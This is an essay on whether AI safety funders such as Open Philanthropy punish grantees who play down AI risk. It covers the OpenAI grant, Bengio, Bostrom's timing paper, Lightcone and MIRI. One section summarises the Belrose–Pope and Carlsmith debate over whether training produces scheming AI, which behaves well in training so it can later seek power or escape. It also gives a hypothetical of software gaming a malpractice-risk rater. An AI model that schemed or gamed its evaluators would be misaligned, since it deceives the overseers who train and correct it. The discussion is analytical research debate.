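Open Philanthropy seems to have let its grant run out without saying why, whereas Musk did explain why he stopped giving to OpenAI. He testified that he stopped paying its rent in 2020 because he no longer trusted Altman after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. He later sued, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president of betraying its mission. By then he owned a competitor, so he also had commercial reasons to attack OpenAI. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the jury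 sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

The most plausible explanation is that another grant in 2020 would not have gotten Open Philanthropy anything it wanted, and that the conflict over Anthropic made a later one very unlikely. Disapproval of OpenAI could have contributed at either time, but nobody has produced direct evidence that it did.

### Whether OpenAI changed sides

OpenAI is a weaker example than it seems of a safety grantee that went over to acceleration. It still describes the danger of AI in much the same terms as its former funder, and has not announced that AI is harmless. When the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Christiano to its board, it praised him for taking seriously the possibility that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks. Such statements are easy for a company to make, but they show hardly any disagreement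 with the funder about the danger.

The one early disagreement Open Philanthropy recorded with OpenAI was about openness. Open Philanthropy suspected from the start that some breakthroughs might need to stay secure, although it was worried about misuse and accidents rather than protecting a commercial product. OpenAI had promised to distribute AI broadly, but it later moved towards its funder's position and licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft. Musk considers this a betrayal of OpenAI's original openness.

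Divergence in action is a better description, but it also needs qualifying, because OpenAI was already speeding AI up before it received the grant. Open Philanthropy knew this, and chose OpenAI partly because it was advancing the state of the art. Afterwards OpenAI did more of the same, with far more money and under much stronger commercial pressure.

The main change was in how OpenAI made decisions. In 2017 it was a nonprofit whose directors could set aside commercial considerations. By 2023 it had investors expecting returns and employees with shares to sell, and both groups helped defeat its directors. Open Philanthropy had paid for influence over those decisions, so the change mattered to it even if OpenAI's stated beliefs stayed the same.

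OpenAI was not sceptical of AI risk, so the end of the grant is almost no evidence about whether safety funders punish sceptics. The case is much better evidence for the insiders' complaint that safety money can speed up AI, though it is an awkward example because the funder knew what OpenAI did and accepted it. Screening grantees for belief in AI risk would not have helped, since OpenAI's leaders would have passed.

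### Whether the grant was a mistake

Benjamin Hoffman, who writes about effective altruism, objected within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, to which donors had pledged about $1 billion, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Others thought Open Philanthropy had got a bargain because its grant was only 3 percent of the amount pledged. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He feared that a year later someone looking for a way to make AI safer would see it and assume OpenAI was a safety organization.

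Several readers disagreed with Hoffman. One doubted that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement, since it had famous founders and was attracting all the talent it wanted. She suggested that OpenAI might have been happy to give Karnofsky a seat for free, and charged for it only to have an excuse for refusing others. Hoffman replied that most such explanations assumed Open Philanthropy had misled the public about its reasons, and that he was considering only the reasons it had given.

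Another reader pointed out that a pledge is not the same as money received, and that $30 million might be a large share of what OpenAI could spend. Hoffman answered that this would be worse, because Open Philanthropy would then be substantially enlarging an organization he thought made AI more dangerous.

Judging by later figures, the money does seem to have mattered. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial pitting him* (2026) reports that Musk, OpenAI's main early funder, gave about $38 million in all, which is only about a quarter more than Open Philanthropy gave. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was about $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered almost a third of that. Hoffman was therefore probably wrong to treat the payment as nominal, but his fallback argument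 is stronger for the same reason.

Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. The fullest version of this argument comes from someone who answered questions about the board seat in an online discussion. The account is now anonymous, but its owner called the funder's side "we", had reread messages from 2016, had discussed the grant with Karnofsky and had been a director of Vicarious, another AI laboratory. The writer was evidently close to the decision, and so was well informed but also likely to have an interest in defending it.

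The writer thought it was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. That is clearly right, because OpenAI had existed for more than a year. The writer's more important claim was that, with less cash, OpenAI would have created its for-profit company and raised its next round sooner, or its first donors would have given more. Altman had apparently not been desperate. The writer remembered him saying, in effect, that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join, with no hard feelings if it didn't. The writer even hoped that Open Philanthropy's participation had slowed AI down.

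A critic in the same discussion answered by comparing research at OpenAI to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw cost $1 million and one ball in a hundred represented a model impressive enough to attract huge investments. If OpenAI had no other money, $30 million would give it about a 26 percent chance of drawing such a ball. If it already had $100 million, the same grant would raise its chance from about 63 to 73 percent. If it had $1 billion, it would almost certainly succeed anyway, and the grant would make practically no difference.

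The numbers are invented, but they show why the pledges matter. The anonymous defender assumed that OpenAI could draw on up to $1 billion from its original donors. This looks optimistic, because Musk gave a total of $38 million and the founders concluded that they needed investors. But the defender also disputed the analogy, because in their experience investors in research laboratories had responded to a good story and small signs of progress, without waiting for one spectacular result. If so, OpenAI would probably have found $30 million somewhere, perhaps on slightly worse terms, and the grant may have sped it up a little, though nobody can say by how much.

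The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. One defender of the grant thought the cash had a tiny effect, but that people with effective altruist motives who worked at OpenAI had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by six months to three years. He thought most of them would probably have worked there without the grant, and that the grant was still good on balance because it had increased OpenAI's attention to alignment. An opponent took his estimate as a reason to think the grant had done even more harm. Both were weighing faster AI development against a more careful OpenAI, and neither had measurements of either effect.

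Stephen Fowler, quoted earlier, argued after Altman's reinstatement that the grant had been a bad decision even on what Open Philanthropy knew in 2017. He said it had given money directly to an organization trying to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can. It had also, he argued, helped OpenAI appear safer than it was and encouraged people to work there, and the board had then proved unable to remove Altman. Fowler wanted objective outsiders to re-examine every major decision involving the people responsible for the grant, among whom he named Karnofsky and Christiano.

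The first reply was that Fowler had left out the purpose of the grant, which was to gain influence rather than speed up research. Even if OpenAI was harmful, trying to influence it was not necessarily a mistake. He was also judging the attempt partly by its outcome. When the board fired Altman, prediction markets indicated a fair chance that he would stay out, and if he had, critics like Fowler might now regard the board seat as a great success. This is a good answer to the claim that the grant was obviously foolish, but a less convincing defence of the result, since Open Philanthropy's influence over OpenAI's board seems to have ended with Toner's resignation, if not before.

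Karnofsky defended the grant to Patel in similar terms. He agreed that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought other considerations mattered too, and that the grant had been largely about taking part in OpenAI's early decisions. The transcript is garbled where he gives his overall verdict, so it is unclear whether he ranked the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones or somewhere in the middle, but he plainly did not think it was among the worst. He also said that no philanthropist could entirely avoid unintended consequences.

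Others objected to Fowler's talk of repercussions. They compared the grant to a hospital or aeroplane accident, where investigators learn more if the people involved don't expect punishment. That approach works well when an organization's leaders investigate their own staff and can require answers. Open Philanthropy's critics could not require answers, and they were questioning the judgment of its leader.

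Open Philanthropy could have satisfied much of this demand by publishing the review it had planned for 2020. Even a short statement of whether OpenAI had met the tests for renewal, without confidential details, would have shown other funders whether Open Philanthropy thought the board seat had been worth the grant.

OpenAI's nonprofit is itself becoming a large safety funder. Christiano, who lived in the same house as Karnofsky in 2017, now sits on the nonprofit's board and on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He can only observe meetings of the company's board.

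## Individual researchers who took safety money and later played down the risk

A single researcher's views are easier to follow than those of an organization such as Epoch AI or OpenAI, whose staff disagree with each other and whose plans change for many reasons. If safety funders punish scepticism, it should be most visible in what happened to individual grantees who publicly said the risk was small.

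Few grantees who played down the risk have come up for grant renewal since they spoke out. The table covers four researchers with links to Open Philanthropy's money. Of these, only Nora Belrose has argued that a central AI risk is tiny. Nick Bostrom has argued for speed while accepting that the risk may be high, and Aidan Gomez went into industry. Yoshua Bengio, included for comparison, became more worried.

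| Researcher | Money | Later view or work | Renewal decision since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora Belrose | $2.64M over four years for her research at EleutherAI | Wrote in 2024 that AI systems are very unlikely to start scheming on their own | Probably not due until about 2027 |
| Nick Bostrom | Support for the Oxford institute he directed | Argued in 2026 that people alive today may gain from faster AI, even at high risk | None, because the institute closed in 2024 |
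| Aidan Gomez | A share of about $2.3M for eight doctoral students in 2019 | Heads the AI company Cohere | None, because a doctoral fellowship simply ends |
| Yoshua Bengio | $1.6M over four years, from a 2017 grant to the institute MILA | Became more worried about AI | MILA received further grants |

### Nora Belrose's grant

Open Philanthropy gave $2,642,273 to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group known for its openly available language models. The grant was for Belrose's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and she could also use it to hire other researchers.

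EleutherAI was an unusual choice for a safety funder because building language models can speed up AI development. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, had earlier turned the group down for this reason, but was interested in paying some of the same people to do alignment research. One of the fund's grantmakers recalled that the applicant then told others that Open Philanthropy had refused EleutherAI because it disliked the group's kind of safety research. Open Philanthropy had not yet evaluated the group. When it did, a senior member of EleutherAI found the process quick and friendly.

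The grant seems to date from the second half of 2023. In February 2024, Belrose and Quintin Pope published an essay rejecting one of the main reasons for fearing advanced AI. It first appeared on the blog AI Optimists, so she was open about her outlook. If she already held these views when Open Philanthropy investigated the grant, it chose to fund a sceptic. That would be better evidence of its openness than continuing to fund someone who changed her mind partway through.

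### The counting argument

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, were replying to a report on scheming by Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy when he wrote it. An AI system schemes if it behaves well in training so that it can gain power later and pursue some other aim. One of the arguments Carlsmith discussed goes like this:

1. A system that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, because it has to care about roughly what the training rewards.
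2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now helps it to pursue that goal later.
3. Among the systems that score well, there are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope respond that the same form of argument can lead to a false conclusion. A neural network can match its training examples by learning the general rule behind them, or by memorizing them and giving arbitrary answers to everything else. There are vastly more ways to memorize the examples than to learn the rule, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce networks that fail on new examples.

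They apply this to a network trained to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has about 430 million digits. The network learned to add from only 992 examples, even though nearly all the assignments that fit those examples are wrong almost everywhere else.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can go wrong in this way by deliberately training some to do badly on new data. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples but scored below 53 percent on unseen ones, where guessing gives 50 percent. Their internal settings were close to those of a network from ordinary training, which scored 98.5 percent. Ordinary training ends up at a good network even though it passes near many bad ones.

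Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that every possibility should get the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who divides tomorrow's weather into "snow" and "no snow" could conclude there is a 50 percent chance of snow, even in July.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has tried to defend the principle by restricting it to fundamental variables, the ones that explain the others. If an AI system's goals explained its behaviour, one could count goals without counting behaviours, and the addition example would no longer be a fair comparison. Belrose and Pope reject this because they do not think goals are fundamental. They expect training to produce many habits, triggered by different situations, that people may later describe as a goal. A separate slot for a goal, with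 general machinery that could pursue anything in the slot, would be inefficient to maintain because the system would have to store information that is useless for its actual task.

They also doubt that a system with an explicit objective would pursue it in every way it could. They imagine hospital software that generates many treatment plans and picks the one that a second program rates as least likely to end in a malpractice suit. Generating more plans would turn up some that exploit flaws in the ratings, such as constantly cleaning the operating room and never operating. Those plans would be bad for the patient, but generating more of them would not lead the software to scheme, for instance by blackmailing the hospital.

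The essay concludes that we should give "very low credence to the spontaneous emergence of scheming", perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

### Replies to Belrose and Pope

Carlsmith thanked them for the essay and said that if the arguments for scheming were all bad, this would be very good news and change his estimate of the overall danger. He agreed that the counting argument was not rigorous. But he preferred a looser version, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously until we know more about what training favours.

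He defended this version with the example of Bob, who ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should think it fairly likely that he had Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he played golf last week, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting would have misled us about the golf, but this is hardly a reason to be confident that he avoided the Chinese restaurants. Similarly, we can't conclude that networks won't scheme just because they learn to add. We would need evidence that training disfavours schemers in particular.

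Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, thought that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and many different settings can produce the same behaviour. Generally, more settings produce simple behaviours than complicated ones. Anyone who counts settings should therefore expect networks to learn simple general rules, as they do. The addition example then no longer counts against arguments of this kind, and the remaining question is whether schemers are simple.

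A later reply, apparently by the researcher Steven Byrnes, argued that specifying a goal of being helpful takes more information than leaving the goal to chance, and that a capable schemer with a random goal would still give the right answers in training. He conceded that deception takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, but thought this might matter very little.

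One participant was unconvinced because much the same reasoning seemed to imply that image recognition and chat assistants should not work. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained an AI player on a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The player learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem, although countless strange rules would also have fitted the altered levels. This result is encouraging about ordinary mistakes but less so about scheming, because the player was far too simple to deceive anyone and a capable schemer would also pass the altered levels.

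Belrose and Pope seriously weaken the simple version of the argument for scheming, and several of their critics accepted that it is weak. Their figure of 0.1 percent is much harder to defend, because refuting one argument for scheming does not make scheming improbable, and their direct evidence about what training favours is brief. They write that networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. They add that networks tend to change their outputs gradually as the inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. Both points are relevant, but neither comes close to supporting a figure that low.

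Carlsmith also pointed out that they had omitted two arguments that depend much less on counting. One is that training might give a system a stray goal early on, and the system might begin to scheme once it understood its situation. The other is that turning the system into a schemer might be the smallest change that gets it a top score. The dispute was still going in May 2026, when *Counting arguments in AI safety* described the general form of counting arguments. These arguments apply only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome, and the two sides disagree about whether we have such a reason.

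Belrose's essay attacked a report by a member of her funder's staff, who replied publicly that he was glad she had published it. In February 2025, a guide to the technical research Open Philanthropy wanted to fund linked to the essay. The link suggests that the funder's staff thought applicants should know about her criticism, though they may have disagreed with it. If her grant began soon after Open Philanthropy approved it, it should run until about the end of 2027, so the funder has probably not yet had to decide whether to renew it.

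### Nick Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a great deal to persuade people that AI could be catastrophic. Until 2024 he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Open Philanthropy supported. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that it would often be worth taking a surprisingly large risk, though he has not decided that the risk is low.

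Like Mechanize's founders, Bostrom argues that more people will die if superintelligence is delayed, because it could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Opponents sometimes compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to a dangerous operation for a heart patient, who may die in surgery but will die before long without it.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With it, they would face the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for the rest of their lives, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

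(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds as long as the risk, *x*, is below about 97 percent, but that threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, and life got no better, the threshold would be about 33 percent.

Delaying the launch might let safety research reduce the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent and each year of research cuts it by a tenth. Waiting a year lowers it to 18 percent and raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, a relative improvement of 2.5 percent. In Bostrom's model, 2.5 percent of people die each year before the launch, so the gain and the loss are about equal and there is little point in waiting. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, which easily outweighs the deaths. The best wait is then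 about nine years, until the risk falls to roughly 20 percent.

An early launch makes sense when safety research is very fast, because the danger is soon gone, and usually also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays make sense in between, when research is slow but still worth waiting for.

The death rate in Bostrom's model is too high for judging short delays. He assumes that people face a constant risk of dying, so an average of 40 remaining years means that one person in 40 dies each year. The real figure is about 0.7 percent. More than three times as many people die in the model's first year because it spreads deaths evenly over all ages, while most people die old. The higher rate makes little difference to the choice between now and never, but it makes a delay of a few years look much worse than it would be. In the example above, the real death rate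 would justify waiting until the risk fell below 10 percent, rather than to about 20 percent.

Bostrom also argues that people should generally wait longer if they care less about the distant future, or if they value extra years less when they already expect many. They should wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. Giving priority to the worst off also favours speed, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and cannot wait as long.

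His most distinctive proposal, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", concerns when to pause. He divides the future into the years before anyone can deploy human-level AI and a possible pause after that point. Safety researchers now have to work on weaker systems and guess what the important ones will be like. Once they have the real system, he expects them to make very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about a year, with diminishing returns after that. He thinks a pause of a few months or years at that stage would often be worthwhile, and that in some cases it would be best to hurry to reach that stage.

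This advice depends on developers being able to stop once they reach human-level AI. Bostrom says competition largely determines how fast companies approach that point, but hopes that a pause afterward may be more a matter of choice. The same competition could easily prevent the pause. If it did, hurrying would have given up years of slower safety research for a period of faster research that never happened.

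He is also wary of pauses that come too early or go wrong. Governments might exempt military projects, work might move to less careful countries, or a temporary halt might become permanent. If computer chips kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively afterward. He says the paper does not by itself imply any particular policy.

### The people Bostrom leaves out

The calculations count only people alive today. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence on his views about AI, found this very uncharacteristic. Much of Bostrom's earlier work emphasized the enormous number of people who could live in the future, and in 2003 he had shown that if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) accuses Bostrom of giving himself deniability, since he can answer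 any complaint about recklessness by saying he was only working out what one ethical view implies.

Bostrom stated the restriction to existing people openly, including in the paper's subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". At the start of the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he had also planned to analyse timing from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but had put this off and might never do it. In a reply to discussion of the paper, he apparently wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse overall. He defended the exercise by saying that governments and voters usually do not care very much about foreigners, and care even less about future generations.

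That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation. But readers can easily miss such a large qualification, and Häggström's fear that powerful people would take the paper as advice was plausible. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced the abstract, which mentions the restriction only as a "person-affecting stance". Import AI (2026), the newsletter of the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, headed its summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

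Häggström also thinks Bostrom misjudges what living people want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Bostrom allows for such caution by giving later years less value, which lengthens the recommended delays. The adjustment does not cover people who care about humanity continuing after them, or who object to someone else taking the gamble for them.

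Häggström's strongest point is about this last group. A heart patient agrees to the operation, but an AI company would be operating on everyone, whether or not they agreed. He wants the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but not unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom's analysis does not mention consent. A favourable average life expectancy cannot replace it, particularly since Bostrom shows that the young and healthy have reason to prefer a later date than the old and sick.

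Bostrom therefore differed from the usual position of safety funders more on speed than on risk, and only under an ethical assumption that he does not fully accept. His funders could not respond by refusing to renew the institute's grants, because the institute had closed two years earlier. He was still in touch with the safety community. In the paper he thanks several of its members for comments, including Tom Davidson, who was on Epoch's board, though this does not show whether they agreed with him.

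### A student who went into industry

Gomez was one of the eight doctoral students in the 2019 class of Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. The class was to receive an estimated $2,325,000 over five years, or about $290,000 per student. He is included here because he went on to head Cohere, which builds large language models for businesses.

This should not have surprised Open Philanthropy much, since its award announcement described Gomez's research as a search for ways to scale single neural networks "towards trillions of parameters". University of Oxford's *Aidan Gomez awarded Open Philanthropy Fellowship* said the same. As with OpenAI, Open Philanthropy had knowingly supported someone already working to make AI more powerful. It told the fellows to act in whatever way they thought would most improve the results of AI progress, so Gomez broke no promise by starting a company.

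The fellowship is better evidence of whom the funder was willing to choose. The funder selected the eight fellows from more than 175 applicants, partly for their interest in AI's long-term, large-scale effects. Their published profiles cover topics such as privacy, bias, fairness, robotics and the reliability of ordinary machine learning, but none mentions extinction or catastrophe. These short profiles reveal little about the fellows' private beliefs, but applicants evidently did not have to express alarm about AI to get the money.

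### Yoshua Bengio and the grant to MILA

In July 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million over four years to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA), a leading academic centre for deep learning. According to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), $1.6 million was for Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal, and $800,000 was for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. Each group got the amount it said it could use productively. Pineau later worked at Meta, another developer of advanced AI, but taking a job there does not amount to saying that AI is safe.

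Bengio had apparently changed his mind shortly before the grant. In a discussion titled *Mila gets a grant for AI safety research*, one person recalled that he had been "pretty dismissive" of the issue at a conference three years earlier. That person attributed the change to a 2017 conference organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Bengio has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about AI.

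Open Philanthropy cited "significant overlap between his perspective on AI safety and ours" as one reason for the grant, along with the quality of his laboratory and the talented students it attracted. This is some of the clearest evidence that a grantee's views can affect a first grant, though it does not show that Open Philanthropy would have refused him if he had held different views.

The published conditions for renewing the grant were mostly about the research. Open Philanthropy said it would probably renew if the research went well and if it and Bengio came to better understand each other's views on why the research was valuable. It would probably not renew if he spent half or more of the money on directions it found unpromising. A sceptic who did useful technical research could meet the conditions about the research itself. Mutual understanding would be harder, since someone who thinks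 AI catastrophe is very unlikely may struggle to agree with a worried funder about why safety research matters.

Open Philanthropy funded the institute again, though on a smaller scale at first. Its list of grants under the institute's old name, *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, contains only one besides the original, for $237,931. That grant, which Open Philanthropy described as following the 2017 one, paid for postdoctoral researchers, students, publications and workshops in a project with Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Open Philanthropy later provided $2 million over two years through a separate grant, *Mila AI safety research*. This came to $1 million a year, compared with $600,000 a year in the original grant.

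Bengio grew more alarmed and his institute eventually got more money, but this doesn't show that his alarm made the difference. The funder's AI budget also grew enormously over those years, and Bengio's laboratory would have been attractive to a safety funder anyway. Showing that his alarm mattered would require a similar laboratory whose leader had become less worried and then asked Open Philanthropy for a renewal.

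## When funders do withdraw money, and whether they should bind grantees

There is no public case of a safety funder dropping one of these researchers for playing down the risk. Funders have withdrawn or refused money for other reasons, and some of the grantees who lost it were more worried about AI than their funders were. This record fits poorly with the outside critics' expectation that funders punish reassuring conclusions and reward alarming ones.

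### Good Ventures narrows its giving

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few smaller areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one programme. After a rapid expansion, its leaders no longer had the time and energy to engage with everything it funded, and they wanted to concentrate on work they felt "more bought in" to. Good Ventures said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, and that it was "not reflective of the value of" the affected grantees' work.

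The statement did not list the areas. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *An update from Good Ventures*, and people who replied to him named some of them. Good Ventures was ending its funding for work on the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and on digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally.

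Many readers thought Dustin Moskovitz was protecting his reputation. When he joined the discussion, he at first seemed to accept this, but then withdrew the remark and said that "PR risk" was too narrow a description. He said each area also used up his attention, political influence and tolerance for stress, which were scarcer than money, so he had cut the areas where he had little conviction and expected the most trouble. For example, he had thought for a long time about funding insect welfare instead of chicken, cow or pig welfare, and still wasn't convinced. He thought research on digital minds might lead people to believe that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on their makers. He also did not want to learn that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed.

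None of these reasons involves a grantee finding that AI is safe. Oliver Habryka came closest to alleging that funding depended on a grantee's conclusions when he said the policy amounted to blacklisting "specific methods, associations or conclusions". The people he knew who worked on digital minds had chosen the subject because of what they expected from AI, and he thought their findings could affect how developers should try to control it. His complaint is partly right, because closing a field penalizes anyone who concludes that the field is important. But the policy mainly excludes a topic, since a researcher who wanted to show that AI systems feel nothing would presumably have lost the money too.

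Moskovitz conceded that the categories were broad. He could not know every grantee, had disagreed with too many past grants to trust the process by default, and did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to leave the exceptions to its staff. He also accepted Habryka's report that the decision had a chilling effect on people in the field, though he had not intended it. Nobody had published a list of forbidden subjects, so cautious grantees had to guess, and some may have avoided subjects that Good Ventures would have tolerated.

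The exits affected work outside AI. Rethink Priorities, formerly Epoch's fiscal sponsor, lost funding for its work on invertebrates and wild animals, according to the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. Another donor agreed to support its insect work through 2026. Rethink Priorities probably also lost money for research on digital sentience.

Good Ventures later reversed part of the decision. In October 2025 Berger wrote that it was again open to funding work on digital minds, and would consider right-of-centre AI policy and a few other subjects case by case, but he did not mention invertebrates.

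### Lightcone's lost funding

Habryka had a personal stake in the argument. He runs LessWrong through a nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, which also owns a conference venue in Berkeley. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million for Lightcone over two years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)*, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the remaining $370,000 was an exit grant for everything else.

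Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw before Good Ventures announced its exits. Habryka recalled that after six months of delays, its grantmakers told him they were interested only in LessWrong. He had been building systems to help other donors give money away, including the one SFF uses, and got the strong impression that the grantmakers thought this was a waste of time. If he read them correctly, they disagreed with him about what was useful, which is an ordinary reason to refuse a grant. The refusal was still unfortunate, because the work might have made the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy.

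Lightcone then lost its funding for LessWrong too because of the 2024 decision. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal by Habryka, says that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to support Lightcone. The reason was "rationality community building", which means helping to organize the people who gather around LessWrong to improve their reasoning. Good Ventures would not fund an organization that did almost any of this, even if there was a strong case for its other work.

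Habryka said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he could cite the funder's own research. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people it thought were doing good work and asked what had helped them. It then estimated how much each organization had spent per unit of impact. The estimate was $46 for LessWrong, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. Only one project on the list, run mostly by volunteers, had spent less per unit than LessWrong.

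Habryka gave more detail in the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He said that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Moskovitz's comments partly support this account. He agreed that he lacked the time to judge cases individually, but he gave several reasons besides reputation.

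Lightcone Infrastructure shrank from about $8 million a year to $3 million. Much of the drop was due to the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had been another of its three largest funders. In December 2025 Lightcone still said that its former funders stayed away because of "political or institutional constraints", not because they doubted its value. Other donors had covered the $3.1 million it needed that year.

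The decision to drop Lightcone counts against the view that safety funders pay for alarm, since Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027* and helped promote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But it also counts against the funders' claim that they renew grants for useful work. Lightcone says its work was useful, and many of the funder's staff apparently agreed, but the donor overruled them.

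Moskovitz overruled his staff about LessWrong and could also overrule them about a sceptic, but a sceptic would give him much less reason to. People already accuse him of paying for panic, and a grantee who publishes a low estimate of the danger helps to rebut them. He would be more embarrassed to have funded a grantee like Mechanize's founders, who tell newspapers that they want to automate every job.

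### Grantees more alarmed than their funder

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest organizations working on the danger of very capable AI, and among the most pessimistic. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided on a single grant of $500,000.

The reason was the quality of the research. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought MIRI's mathematical work was less likely to reduce the danger than other approaches. They also agreed that it would probably be of little use if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's systems, according to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016). These doubts look reasonable now, since MIRI reconsidered its strategy in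 2021 and 2022 and scaled back its alignment research.

However, Open Philanthropy soon gave more. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes a renewal of $3.75 million over three years, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* describes a grant of $2.65 million over two years. The next grant was $7.7 million. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that a committee's combined judgments had determined the amount.

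This gives the outside critics some support. Open Philanthropy made the first grant despite strong reservations, partly because MIRI had been early to describe the problem of giving AI the right values. A sceptical institute with equally doubtful research might not have been treated as patiently. But the four grants total $14.6 million, less than the roughly $21.8 million that Open Philanthropy gave Epoch between 2022 and April 2025, when several of Epoch's researchers were openly sceptical of the danger. The comparison is a little unfair because Open Philanthropy had a far smaller budget in its earlier years, but it is hard to see a preference for the most alarmed grantees in these totals.

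Around 2022 MIRI turned from research to warning the public about the race to build superintelligence. There is no obvious public record of Open Philanthropy funding or refusing it after that. MIRI relied for several years on large donations from 2020 and 2021. It then held its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million, and MIRI (2025) reported that SFF would match the first $1.6 million. About 350 donors gave just over $1.8 million, which brought the total to $3.4 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) calls this the strongest fundraising result in MIRI's history, although it was just over half the target.

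There is less evidence about groups that campaign for a pause in AI development. People in the safety community complain that the largest funder avoids these groups, but no funder seems to have published a refusal with its reasons. Moskovitz's comments suggest one possible explanation. He listed political influence among his scarce resources and said he worried about retribution for his political work in the United States. A donor with those worries might well avoid a group that pickets AI companies, even if he shares its fears.

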